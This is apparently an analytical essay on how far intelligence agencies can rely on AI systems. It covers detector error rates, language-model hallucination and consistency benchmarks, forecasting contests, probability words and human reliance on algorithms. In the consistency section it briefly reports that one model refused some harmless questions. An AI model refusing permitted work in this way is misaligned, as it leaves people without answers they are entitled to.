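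The things in the data can also look different, as when snow falls or an agency buys a new camera. Or a sign can change its meaning. Gaps in a ship's tracking signal might suggest smuggling until someone starts jamming signals in the strait, and then innocent ships will have gaps too. If the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 5%, the share of correct flags from the watched port would fall from 91% to 68%. The uncertainty estimates that Tomsett and colleagues recommended are meant to detect inputs unlike the training data. They might well detect the effect of snow, but they would probably miss the jamming, because a gap in the signal looks the same as before.

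Stracuzzi and Speed, who liken such software to a virus test, note that a test may not detect new mutations as well as the original strain. Unlike a virus, an adversary might also learn how the software works and deliberately evade it. The software's measured error rates come from ships whose owners weren't trying to fool it. A smuggler who learns that gaps in the tracking signal attract attention will leave the signal on. If enough smugglers did this that the software caught 50% of guilty ships instead of 95%, it would miss 500 weapons shipments from the watched port instead of 50. Yet 85% of its flags would still be right, compared with 91% before, so the officers who follow up the flags would hardly notice a difference.

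Stracuzzi and Speed raise the possibility that someone could manipulate a system into reporting too much confidence, and they list detecting manipulation among the gaps in research. False confidence could do more harm than an ordinary wrong label, because a low confidence score is one of the few things that would prompt an analyst to look again.

Random inspections of ships the software didn't flag offer some protection, because they measure how many guilty ships it misses and smugglers can't avoid them by learning what it looks for. But they work well only where guilty ships are fairly common. In the ocean traffic, inspectors who searched 1,000 unflagged ships would most likely find nothing.

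### The rule of three

A system with a true error rate of *e* has a (1 − *e*)^*n* chance of handling *n* cases without a mistake. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 cases in a row with no errors, because a system with a 1% error rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting through that many. For small error rates, the number of cases needed for 95% confidence is close to 3 / *e*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

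A short run of cases is therefore very weak evidence of reliability. After ten cases with no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases with no mistakes, or more than 470 with one mistake.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future cases. Three hundred photographs of launchers at the same parade provide little more evidence than one. To show that software misses fewer than 5% of guilty ships, testers need about 60 guilty ships, and the software must catch them all. They would have to search some 60,000 ships in ocean traffic to find that many. In practice they would use ships that inspectors had caught before, which are the ones people already knew how to catch.

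An agency's everyday work doesn't fully show how reliable the software is, because staff investigate the ships it flags. They soon learn how many flags are false alarms, but they hear about a ship the software missed only if its cargo turns up somewhere else.

There are too few high-level assessments to show how reliable an AI system is. At the Joint Intelligence Committee's rate of 47 a year, it would take more than six years without a mistake to show an error rate below 1%, even if every assessment contained a judgement that depended on the same system and it soon became clear whether each judgement was right. The supplier would have replaced the system many times by then.

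### How often language models guess

Language models do have large enough test records, though on questions from outside intelligence work. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which measures what a model can recall and whether it recognises gaps in its knowledge. The researchers' employer, the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has since removed the questions that had become too easy.

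Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" that is easy to misread. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, which doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are false.

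The share of answers that are wrong is more relevant to someone who reads them. The firm doesn't highlight this share, but readers can calculate it from the scores it publishes for several models. The figures for the two Gemini models and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.2 come from the test's own page.

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
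|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

(The figures are rounded, and some are worked out from the published accuracy, net score and hallucination rate.)

Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly by a wide margin, but each answer it gives is about three times as likely to be false as one from Gemini 4 Argon. An agency would therefore have good reason to prefer Fable 5.2 for suggesting leads that an analyst will check, and Argon for facts that nobody will check. Reliability also depends on the model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium, so an accreditation that named only the model would omit important information.

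These questions test recall, and they are deliberately hard. Answering questions about a ship's manifest that an analyst has supplied is a reading task, with different error rates. But a chatbot may still guess when the manifest doesn't contain the answer. If the model had declined to answer the American analyst, the analyst would have had to go back to the sources.

### How consistent they are

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers asked each model every question six times, then estimated how often it would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

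The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 right in only 85.8% of families. Claude Opus 5.5 fell much further, from 91% to 63%, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions. Some drop is expected because a model has 16 chances to fail instead of one. If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The best models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions.

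Because of that concentration, asking a model the same question again is a poor way for an analyst to check an answer. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, would get 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times. It repeated most of its mistakes, so asking again would expose few of them. Weaker models' answers varied more. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time.

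About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often from misjudging a position or direction or from miscounting objects. More reasoning did little to help. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its consistency score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3 on visual ones. This is a reason for caution about asking a general-purpose chatbot how many vehicles are in a photograph. It isn't evidence against Maven's object detectors, which are specialised systems of a different kind.

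Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the error rates they report are probably higher than users would see on everyday questions of the same kind. Among the questions each company's models failed, the answers contained expressions of doubt or alternatives 39% of the time for Anthropic, 14% for Google and 7% for OpenAI. The researchers didn't count such hedges in correct answers, so their results don't show whether a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong.

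### Strategic judgements

Questions about mugs can be answered the same day, but it may take years to learn whether a foreign government intends to attack its neighbour. Bacastow quotes the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, who says intelligence can offer "proximate reality" rather than truth. Bacastow also notes that even what experts accept as true is often provisional.

Bacastow doubts that an agency always wants AI to perform as well as human experts, which is the standard some people propose for judging it. In his historical example, the CIA watched the Eastern Bloc for decades, overestimated the regimes' grip on power, and did not foresee the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989. If testers in 1988 had scored a system by its agreement with the CIA's analysts, it would have scored well for making the same mistake.

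Warnings are also hard to score, because a good one can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a system correctly warns of ten planned attacks. Governments respond to six of the warnings by reinforcing the target, and the attackers give up. Those six warnings then look like false alarms, and the system scores four out of ten. It would have scored ten out of ten if governments had ignored every warning. Investigators may later find the cancelled attack orders and correct the record, but usually long after anyone needed to know how far to trust the system.

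Forecasting contests avoid part of this difficulty by fixing the question, the deadline and the source of the answer in advance. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has run several that compare AI systems with professional forecasters. One question in its spring 2026 contest was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The organisers had to annul 30 of the 327 questions, even though they were written to be scored.

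When the event in a yes-or-no question happens, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

A score of zero means a tie. If the bots gave 60% to something that happened and the professionals gave it 73%, the bots would score about −20, which was the bots' average score in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they averaged −0.26 in the latest contest, a difference much too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

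Other evidence also indicates that the gap has nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. However, the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he called them close to human performance and disclosed work with an AI forecasting company.

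The main objection comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts. Its *Not So Fast* argues that many ForecastBench questions can be settled from a database, while decision-makers bring the company novel geopolitical situations on which there is little data. The company has an obvious interest, but the point is fair. Tesla has reported its deliveries many times, so any forecaster has a base rate to start from, but no such series exists for a particular leader's decision to go to war.

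So these contests give good grounds for relying on the best AI systems about as much as on a professional forecaster for short-term questions about public events. They are weaker evidence about a five-year judgement drawn from secret sources. An agency could get better evidence by holding its own contests on classified questions. It could break "Will this state attack within five years?" into questions that events will settle within months, such as whether the state calls up reservists by March, and record the probabilities from the system and the analysts before the answers are known. Success on the shorter questions wouldn't guarantee success on the five-year one, but it would be more of a track record than most strategic judgements have now.

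### When a second source helps

The British officials in the CETaS exercise wanted corroboration, which can greatly reduce the risk of error if it is independent. If two sources are each wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 5% × 5% = 0.25% of cases. If the second source repeats the first, both are wrong in 5% of cases.

Even occasional copying can make two sources much more likely to be wrong together. Suppose the second source repeats the first one time in ten and is otherwise independent. Both are then wrong in 0.9 × 0.25% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.7% of cases, nearly three times the 0.25% expected with full independence.

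Independent corroboration is most valuable where the base rate is low. In the ocean traffic, 9% of the software's flags were right. Suppose an agency adds a second detector that has the same error rates but relies on unrelated evidence, such as readings from a chemical sensor at a port. Both detectors would flag about 9 of the 10 guilty ships and 1 of the 9,990 innocent ones, so 90% of the ships that both flagged would be guilty. Running the first detector again on the same data would leave the figure at 9%.

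AI systems from different companies are less independent than they appear. In *Humanity's First Exam*, which tested models on families of similar questions, models from different companies tended to fail on the same question within a family. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong but had little trouble with the other three. An analyst who put that question to three companies' chatbots could easily have received the same wrong answer from all three.

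In a survey after the spring forecasting contest, the makers of ten leading bots all told Metaculus that they used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, and nine used the same version. Adding more bots didn't necessarily help. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best on their own. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the betting-market prices it had been shown. A minister who received both the market's estimate and the model's would have thought they were independent, when the model's mostly repeated the market's.

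Secret sources can share a weakness in the same way. A forged manifest would mislead a chatbot, an analyst who read it carefully, and an agent in the port office who had seen a copy. Before counting their reports as three separate ones, the all-source analyst has to trace each to its underlying evidence and ask whether one forgery, fault or deception could have produced them all. If the analyst can't tell, it is safer to count them as one.

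## Whether stated uncertainty is understood as it was meant

Suppose an analyst has allowed for a system's measured error rates and reached a judgement that is about 70% likely to be right. The decision-maker still has to learn that the figure is 70%. Intelligence reports usually convey it with a word such as "likely", and most forecasts need such a word. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) cites a collection of 1,514 strategic intelligence forecasts in which analysts expressed certainty less than a third of the time.

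### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

In a March 1951 estimate, American intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, of the CIA's Office of National Estimates, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed the wording with him. Their answers ranged from 80 to 20 against an attack to 80 to 20 in favour.

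Kent told this story in 1964 in *Words of Estimative Probability*. The estimate's writers had disagreed before any reader saw it, but the vague phrase kept them from noticing. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether its board had spent five months agreeing only on words.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table to prevent this. They first tried 11 phrases but decided such fine distinctions were unjustified and settled on five: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%). Each had a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points. They kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out putting adjectives such as "serious" in front of it.

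Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" resisted his table, arguing that it gave language a bogus precision. Kent conceded that many readers are poets too, and won't notice a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Writers who wanted precision also used different systems. Photo-interpreters wrote "probable" when their evidence was about as strong as Kent's "almost certain" required, so a reader who had learned Kent's table would have underestimated the likelihood they meant by nearly 20 percentage points. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion survey by Wark, found general agreement about "probable" and much disagreement about other terms.

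### The British and American scales

Kent's idea became normal practice only after the Iraq war. Dhami and Mandel (2021) report in *Words or numbers?* that virtually all the intelligence organisations that then adopted rules on probability chose a fixed list of terms, each tied to a numerical range. The UK's list is the Probability Yardstick. The American list is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which also allows a second set of terms, such as "probable" for "likely".

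| UK term | UK range | US term | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to about 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

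The British and American scales nearly agree about "likely" but differ at lower probabilities. If an attack has a 42% chance, a British analyst should call it a "realistic possibility" (the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban) and an American should call it "unlikely". A minister who read both reports might think that the two services disagreed. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces NATO's 2016 scale, in which "likely" covers 60% to 90%. If an allied analyst using that scale writes "likely" to mean 85%, a reader in London could therefore take it to mean 75% at most. Mandel also led a NATO research group, SAS-114, whose 2020 final report collected the schemes that different intelligence organisations use and includes a chapter called "Variants of Vague Verbiage".

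Even a reader who knows the right scale may find a probability word too imprecise to act on. A commander who will board a ship only if the probability of guilt is above 70% can't tell whether "likely" meets that threshold, because on the British scale it means 55% to 75%.

### How people read the words

Most readers don't know the scale by heart, and giving them a copy helps little. The UN's climate panel defines "very likely" as more than 90% and "likely" as more than 66%. Ho and colleagues analysed the answers of British and Australian volunteers who read eight sentences from the panel's reports and gave their best estimate of the probability each phrase was meant to convey. Although the volunteers could consult the panel's table, only 27% of the British estimates and 25% of the Australian ones fell within the panel's ranges.

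Ho and colleagues then tried scales based on how a separate group of Americans ordinarily used the words. These ranges contained more of the estimates, but still only 41% to 50%. Part of the improvement came from widening the ranges at the extremes, since a wider range will usually contain more estimates. "Very likely", for example, now began at 65% or 75%, depending on the method.

For intelligence, the researchers asked 34 Canadian analysts to rate how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100%, fitted each of eight common phrases. They built new scales from the ratings and checked them against the answers of 27 British analysts. The new scales worked better than those then used by the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence, two scales that defined every phrase differently from each other. The current British Yardstick should do better than its predecessor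 because, according to UK government guidance, its terms and ranges are informed by research and match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible.

A good scale is also useful only if analysts use it. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, found that analysts express uncertainty in many different ways, never use some of the official phrases, and may use others in unintended ways.

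### Whether adding numbers helps

David Budescu's earlier experiments, which Mandel and Irwin summarise, compared three ways of presenting the climate panel's sentences. One group had no guidance, another could consult the table, and a third saw the number beside the word, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". The third group's readings were closest to the intended meaning, and later studies in 24 countries and 17 languages found the same advantage. An intelligence report therefore conveys uncertainty better with a figure in the sentence than with a glossary at the back.

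Mandel and Irwin tested whether forecasts need probability words such as "likely". In an experiment with 1,202 adults from the United States and Canada, they showed participants NATO's probability scale and an invented intelligence forecast about 1,000 civilians displaced in a humanitarian crisis. Some participants read that it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half would survive, or that half would die. Others saw the word followed by its range, such as 60% to 90%, and others saw only the range. Everyone then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. Estimates agreed better with the scale, on all three measures, when the forecast included numbers than when it used words alone. People given numbers also distinguished high probabilities from low ones better and were less likely to default to 50%. Showing the word with the range did not improve on showing the range alone.

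The task partly guarantees this result, since someone who has just read "60% to 90%" can pick a figure in between. The result is still good evidence that numbers preserved the analyst's meaning where the words did not, but it doesn't show that people make better decisions with numbers, because the participants had no decision to make.

Senior officers may not want numbers. In *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, Isaksen and McNaught (2019) interviewed eight analysts and ten Norwegian military users of intelligence, mostly flag officers (generals and admirals). Most of the officers preferred to receive likelihoods in words, whereas several earlier studies had found that senders prefer words and receivers prefer numbers. Ten interviews are too few to overturn those studies, and they recorded the officers' preferences without testing their understanding. It was unclear whether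 the officers connected the words with the official percentages. Still, generals can usually decide how their staff write reports, so a format they dislike may not last.

Printing both the word and the number, as in "likely (about 65%)", is a sensible compromise. It did no harm in Mandel and Irwin's experiment, but they cite a medical study in which people overestimated a treatment's risks much more when a word such as "common" appeared with the number.

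The reason the British guidance gives for avoiding numbers is that they might make a judgement look too precise, when most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data. This is a fair objection to "63%", but "between 60% and 70%" honestly expresses a rough judgement and is still more informative than "likely". According to an article published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages into two of its main product lines in 1976 but later dropped the experiment. The case for numbers is stronger for AI-enriched intelligence than it was then, because a classifier's output usually starts as a number that testers can compare with results, and turning it into a word discards information the agency already has.

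### Probability and analytical confidence

Reports often give a rating of analytical confidence alongside the probability, and readers easily confuse the two. The probability is how likely a judgement is to be true, while analytical confidence describes how sound and stable the basis for that probability is. In Britain, confidence is high, moderate or low, depending on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is.

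Suppose two ships each have a 60% chance of carrying weapons. For the first ship, analysts have studied years of records and several independent sources, and nothing they could collect this week would change the figure much. For the second, they have one intercepted message, and a satellite image due tomorrow is equally likely to raise the figure to 95% or lower it to 25%. Those two outcomes average 60%, but the analysts' confidence should be high for the first ship and low for the second. A commander whose threshold for boarding is 50% should board the first ship now. If the second can safely be shadowed for a day, it makes sense to wait, because the image has an even chance of lowering the figure below the threshold.

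All the Norwegian officers and analysts agreed that decision-makers need to know whether more collection would make a difference, but the officers found statements of confidence hard to interpret. A sentence such as "tomorrow's satellite image could reverse this judgement" would be more informative to them than "low confidence". British reports can include this information because the confidence rating comes with a statement of what is causing the doubt and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

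American experience suggests that the ratings alone are confusing. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, gives two invented examples. In the first, a country "probably will invade" its neighbour tomorrow, with moderate confidence, which makes sense. In the second, the invasion will "almost certainly" happen, with low confidence, which the paper calls nonsensical. Poor evidence can't normally justify near-certainty, so probability and confidence are different but not independent. After senior readers complained, officials issued guidance in 2013 on keeping the two apart, and since 2015 Directive 203 has forbidden analysts to put both in one sentence. The university's paper found that the confusion continued and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate", which would make the rating little help in deciding which reports to rely on.

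AI adds another meaning of "confidence". When a classifier reports 95% confidence that an object is a missile launcher, the figure is meant as a probability, though its accuracy depends on how well the system is calibrated. If a minister is told that the object was "identified with high confidence", the minister may think analysts have judged the evidence to be strong, when they have only one score from one image. Reports could avoid this by calling the software's figure a probability and keeping "confidence" for the analysts' rating of the evidence.

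### Iraq and the gist of a report

A reader can understand every word and number in a report and still not keep them in mind. Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, holds that people store both the exact wording of what they read and its gist, or general meaning, and that adults mostly decide using the gist. The gist of a risk can be as crude as "some danger" or "no danger". On this theory, a minister who reads a single-source judgment, made with moderate confidence, that an attack is likely (about 65%) may later remember only that an attack is coming.

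Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which people choose between saving 200 people out of 600 for certain and taking a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option, but when the same outcomes are described as deaths, most people gamble. Reyna and Brainerd found that this difference largely disappeared when they left out the words about saving nobody, although the numbers still implied that outcome. They concluded that people had been comparing "some are saved" with "perhaps nobody is saved". Mandel's alternative explanation is that many people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200. The theory isn't settled, and applying it to ministers means extrapolating from ordinary people's choices.

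If readers remember the gist of a report rather than its wording, the report should make its main limitation part of that gist. "We may be wrong, because this comes from one man we have never met" is harder to forget than "moderate confidence". Readers may also treat a 70% judgement as settled, especially if they are too sure of their own views. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found widespread overconfidence in the judgements of about 2,000 national security officials.

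The British government's use of intelligence on Iraq shows how the uncertainty stated in an assessment can be lost before a decision is made. In March 2002, the Joint Intelligence Committee described the intelligence on Iraq's weapons programmes as "sporadic and patchy". That September, as the government published a dossier on those weapons, Tony Blair told the House of Commons that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". Lord Butler's review concluded in 2004 that the dossier had not made the committee's warnings about the limits of its intelligence clear enough, and may have led readers to think the evidence was fuller and firmer than it was.

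The dossier stated that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order, but did not explain that the intelligence was thought to refer to short-range battlefield weapons. Some newspapers took the claim as a threat to British bases in Cyprus. Butler found that the claim should not have appeared without that explanation.

Sir John Chilcot's inquiry went further in 2016. Blair had written in his foreword to the dossier that the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Chilcot found that it had not, and that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Blair so. He also found that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

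The dossier was meant to persuade Parliament and the public, and people making a case have a reason to drop its caveats, so forgetting the detail can't be the whole explanation. A better scale of words for uncertainty would not have removed that reason. It might have helped to require the analysts to approve any public summary of their judgements, including its foreword, and to object if a limitation was missing.

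### Two systems with the same rating

The 2024 UK proposal from Hughes and colleagues would deliberately remove detail by reducing many technical measures of an AI system to accuracy and consistency, and then to one rating. They call this "dimensionality reduction", and it follows existing practice, in which a minister sees a summary of the sources rather than the sources themselves.

Systems with opposite faults can receive the same rating. Suppose testers try two detectors on the same 1,000 ships, 100 of which carry weapons. Detector A tends to raise false alarms, while detector B tends to miss weapons.

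| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty ships missed | 5 | 45 |
| Innocent ships flagged | 45 | 5 |
| Ships classified correctly | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that a flagged ship is guilty | 68% | 92% |
| Chance that an unflagged ship is guilty | 0.6% | 4.8% |

Each detector makes 50 mistakes, so they are equally accurate in the usual sense. If both repeat these results in later trials, they are also equally consistent and receive the same rating. But a commander who will board a ship only if the chance of weapons aboard is above 80% should act on a flag from B and not on one from A. A harbour master who will admit a ship only if that chance is below 1% should accept A's all-clear and refuse B's. Anyone who knew only the rating would treat the two detectors alike and get one of these decisions wrong.

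Hughes and colleagues reply that decision-makers are short of time. A minister with ten minutes to read a paper on the Middle East isn't going to compare false alarms with misses, and might well not read a second or third rating.

That reply is persuasive about how much information a minister can use, but the one rating could describe the judgement in the report instead of the system. If the new ships resemble those in the test, the analyst would write "highly likely (about 90%)" for a ship that B has flagged and "likely (about 70%)" for one that A has flagged. The minister would still read only one phrase and one number, and they would reflect the difference between the detectors. Analysts would have to consult the full error rates for each judgement. A single rating of the system would then be useful mainly for deciding which systems need closer attention.

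Stating the number matters most when the probability is very low. On the Yardstick, 0.6% and 4.8% are both a "remote chance", although the second is eight times the first. If the weapon could destroy a port, that difference might determine whether the ship may enter. Layered reports could put the error rates below the top line for readers who want them, but the top line should include any figure the decision depends on.

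The rating would affect both the probability and the analytical confidence, so it also risks repeating the American confusion, and a reader may discount a judgement twice for the same weakness. When confidence is lower, the report should explain what doubt remains beyond the errors that the probability already allows for.

### Probability words from language models

Analysts increasingly use language models to draft and summarise reports, so software now chooses some of the probability words and interprets others. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhisheng Tang, Ke Shen and Mayank Kejriwal compared the probabilities that models such as GPT-4 assigned to these words with those that people gave. The probabilities matched for some words but not for others, and the results also varied with the gender mentioned in a sentence and with the language used,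 English or Chinese.

Catarina Belem and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), asked language models to estimate how sure a speaker was of a claim from the speaker's words. Most of the models gave numbers similar to people's, but the models' numbers depended far more on whether the claim was true. A model summarizing intelligence could therefore strengthen an analyst's "possibly" when the claim fits what the model learned in training, and weaken it when the claim is surprising, though surprising claims are often the ones an agency most wants to pass on accurately.

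Readers also judge a model's answers by features of its prose that have little to do with accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read models' explanations of their answers overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal estimate of its accuracy, people's confidence matched the model's actual accuracy more closely.

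All three studies used models that are now outdated, and newer ones may handle probability words better. But they can't solve the problem alone, because "likely" means different things in London, in Washington and at NATO, and a model can't identify the intended meaning unless someone specifies it. An agency can instruct its drafting tool to use the Yardstick and to copy any percentage from the source unchanged. It can also have a second program list every probability word in the draft next to the original wording, so that an analyst can see where "possibly" has become "probably".

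## Whether warnings, training and experience change how far people rely on a machine

A commander may understand that a system is wrong in one case out of ten and still rely on it as much as before. Psychologists have tested how people use a machine's advice, and two of their best-known findings seem to conflict. One is that people abandon a good algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The other is that people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person.

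### After the machine makes a mistake

For *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies with 2,367 participants. In three of them, people read the applications of past business students and forecast how well each student had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes. Before the rounds that paid a bonus, participants chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's (usually their own). Some had first seen how the model did on earlier cases, some had seen how the person did, some had seen both, and some neither.

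People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in predictions about the students and 90–97% larger in predictions about the airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that made the comparison, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Those who saw both the model's results and the human results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better.

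Participants seem to have judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also expected far too much of the model. In one airline study, people who had seen no results expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got 6 right.

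### Before anyone sees a mistake

The opposite result comes from Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, read some advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Half of them thought it came from an algorithm and half thought it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

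weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds, was advised 163 and then moved to 152 gave the advice a weight of 9 / 20 = 45%. The average weight was 45% when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people.

The two sets of experiments are more consistent than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants favoured the algorithm without having seen it perform. In Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 studies, people who hadn't seen the model perform also mostly preferred it, or were about evenly split. So people often favour an algorithm at first and lose confidence when they see it make mistakes. People's attachment to their own opinions also matters. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 88% of people preferred an algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but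 only 66% preferred it to their own. This attachment can't fully explain the loss of confidence, because Dietvorst and colleagues found the same loss when the alternative was a stranger's forecast.

How far people rely on a machine also depends on the task. A 2025 analysis of more than 160 studies, described by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't need to be tailored to an individual. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from research on consumers and found a slight aversion to AI on average, which varied with the kind of AI and the setting. A minister might therefore accept software that counts vehicles but reject software that assesses a particular leader's intentions, much as the British officials in the CETaS exercise did.

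Ministers rarely learn whether a past assessment was right, so most of them probably resemble Logg and colleagues' participants until a failure becomes public. Then a single vivid case, such as the Chinese cargo ship, could put them off unrelated tools. They may also blame the wrong party. In *Trustable AI*, Dorton and Harper recount an incident aboard an American aircraft carrier whose software labelled each contact as the most dangerous thing it couldn't rule out. A junior sailor who didn't know about this setting reported an air threat that could not have been there, and the officer in charge nearly called the crew to battle stations. The officer lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and their whole section, and they needed almost half the deployment to regain it. If ministers react similarly, an AI error could damage their trust in analysts, who are best placed to catch later errors.

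### Seventy security professionals

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online. Logg and colleagues also tested 70 people who worked in American national security and compared them with 301 members of the public. Everyone estimated the weight of the man in the photograph, and the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally start to leave the European Union before July 2017.

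The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, while the public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm. When the advice came from an algorithm, the public's forecasts were more accurate than the professionals'. This is weak evidence that ignoring algorithms makes professionals less accurate, because it depends on only three events and the advice about one of them was bad. It put the chance of sanctions at 12%, but the sanctions happened, so people were right to ignore it on that question. The evidence that professionals discounted the advice is stronger.

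Officials may also have motives that students in a laboratory lack. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) uses a theoretical model to show how workers might override a good algorithm to protect their reputations, since following it could suggest that they have little ability. A senior official whose standing depends on judgement could easily feel that pressure. It may be weaker for a minister, who is supposed to take advice, but none of the research covered here has measured it in either group.

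### A little knowledge of AI

If people rely on AI badly because they know little about it, those who know more should rely on it more sensibly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a more complicated prediction on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by comparing features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They had five practice rounds and were told the answer each time. In ten further rounds, some features were hidden and participants had seven or ten seconds to answer.

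After most of those answers, participants received advice and could change their minds. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Separate questions measured each person's background in AI, combining factual knowledge, familiarity from news and conversation, and experience of programming or using AI.

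People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little are overconfident, and people who know a lot can see both its uses and its limits.

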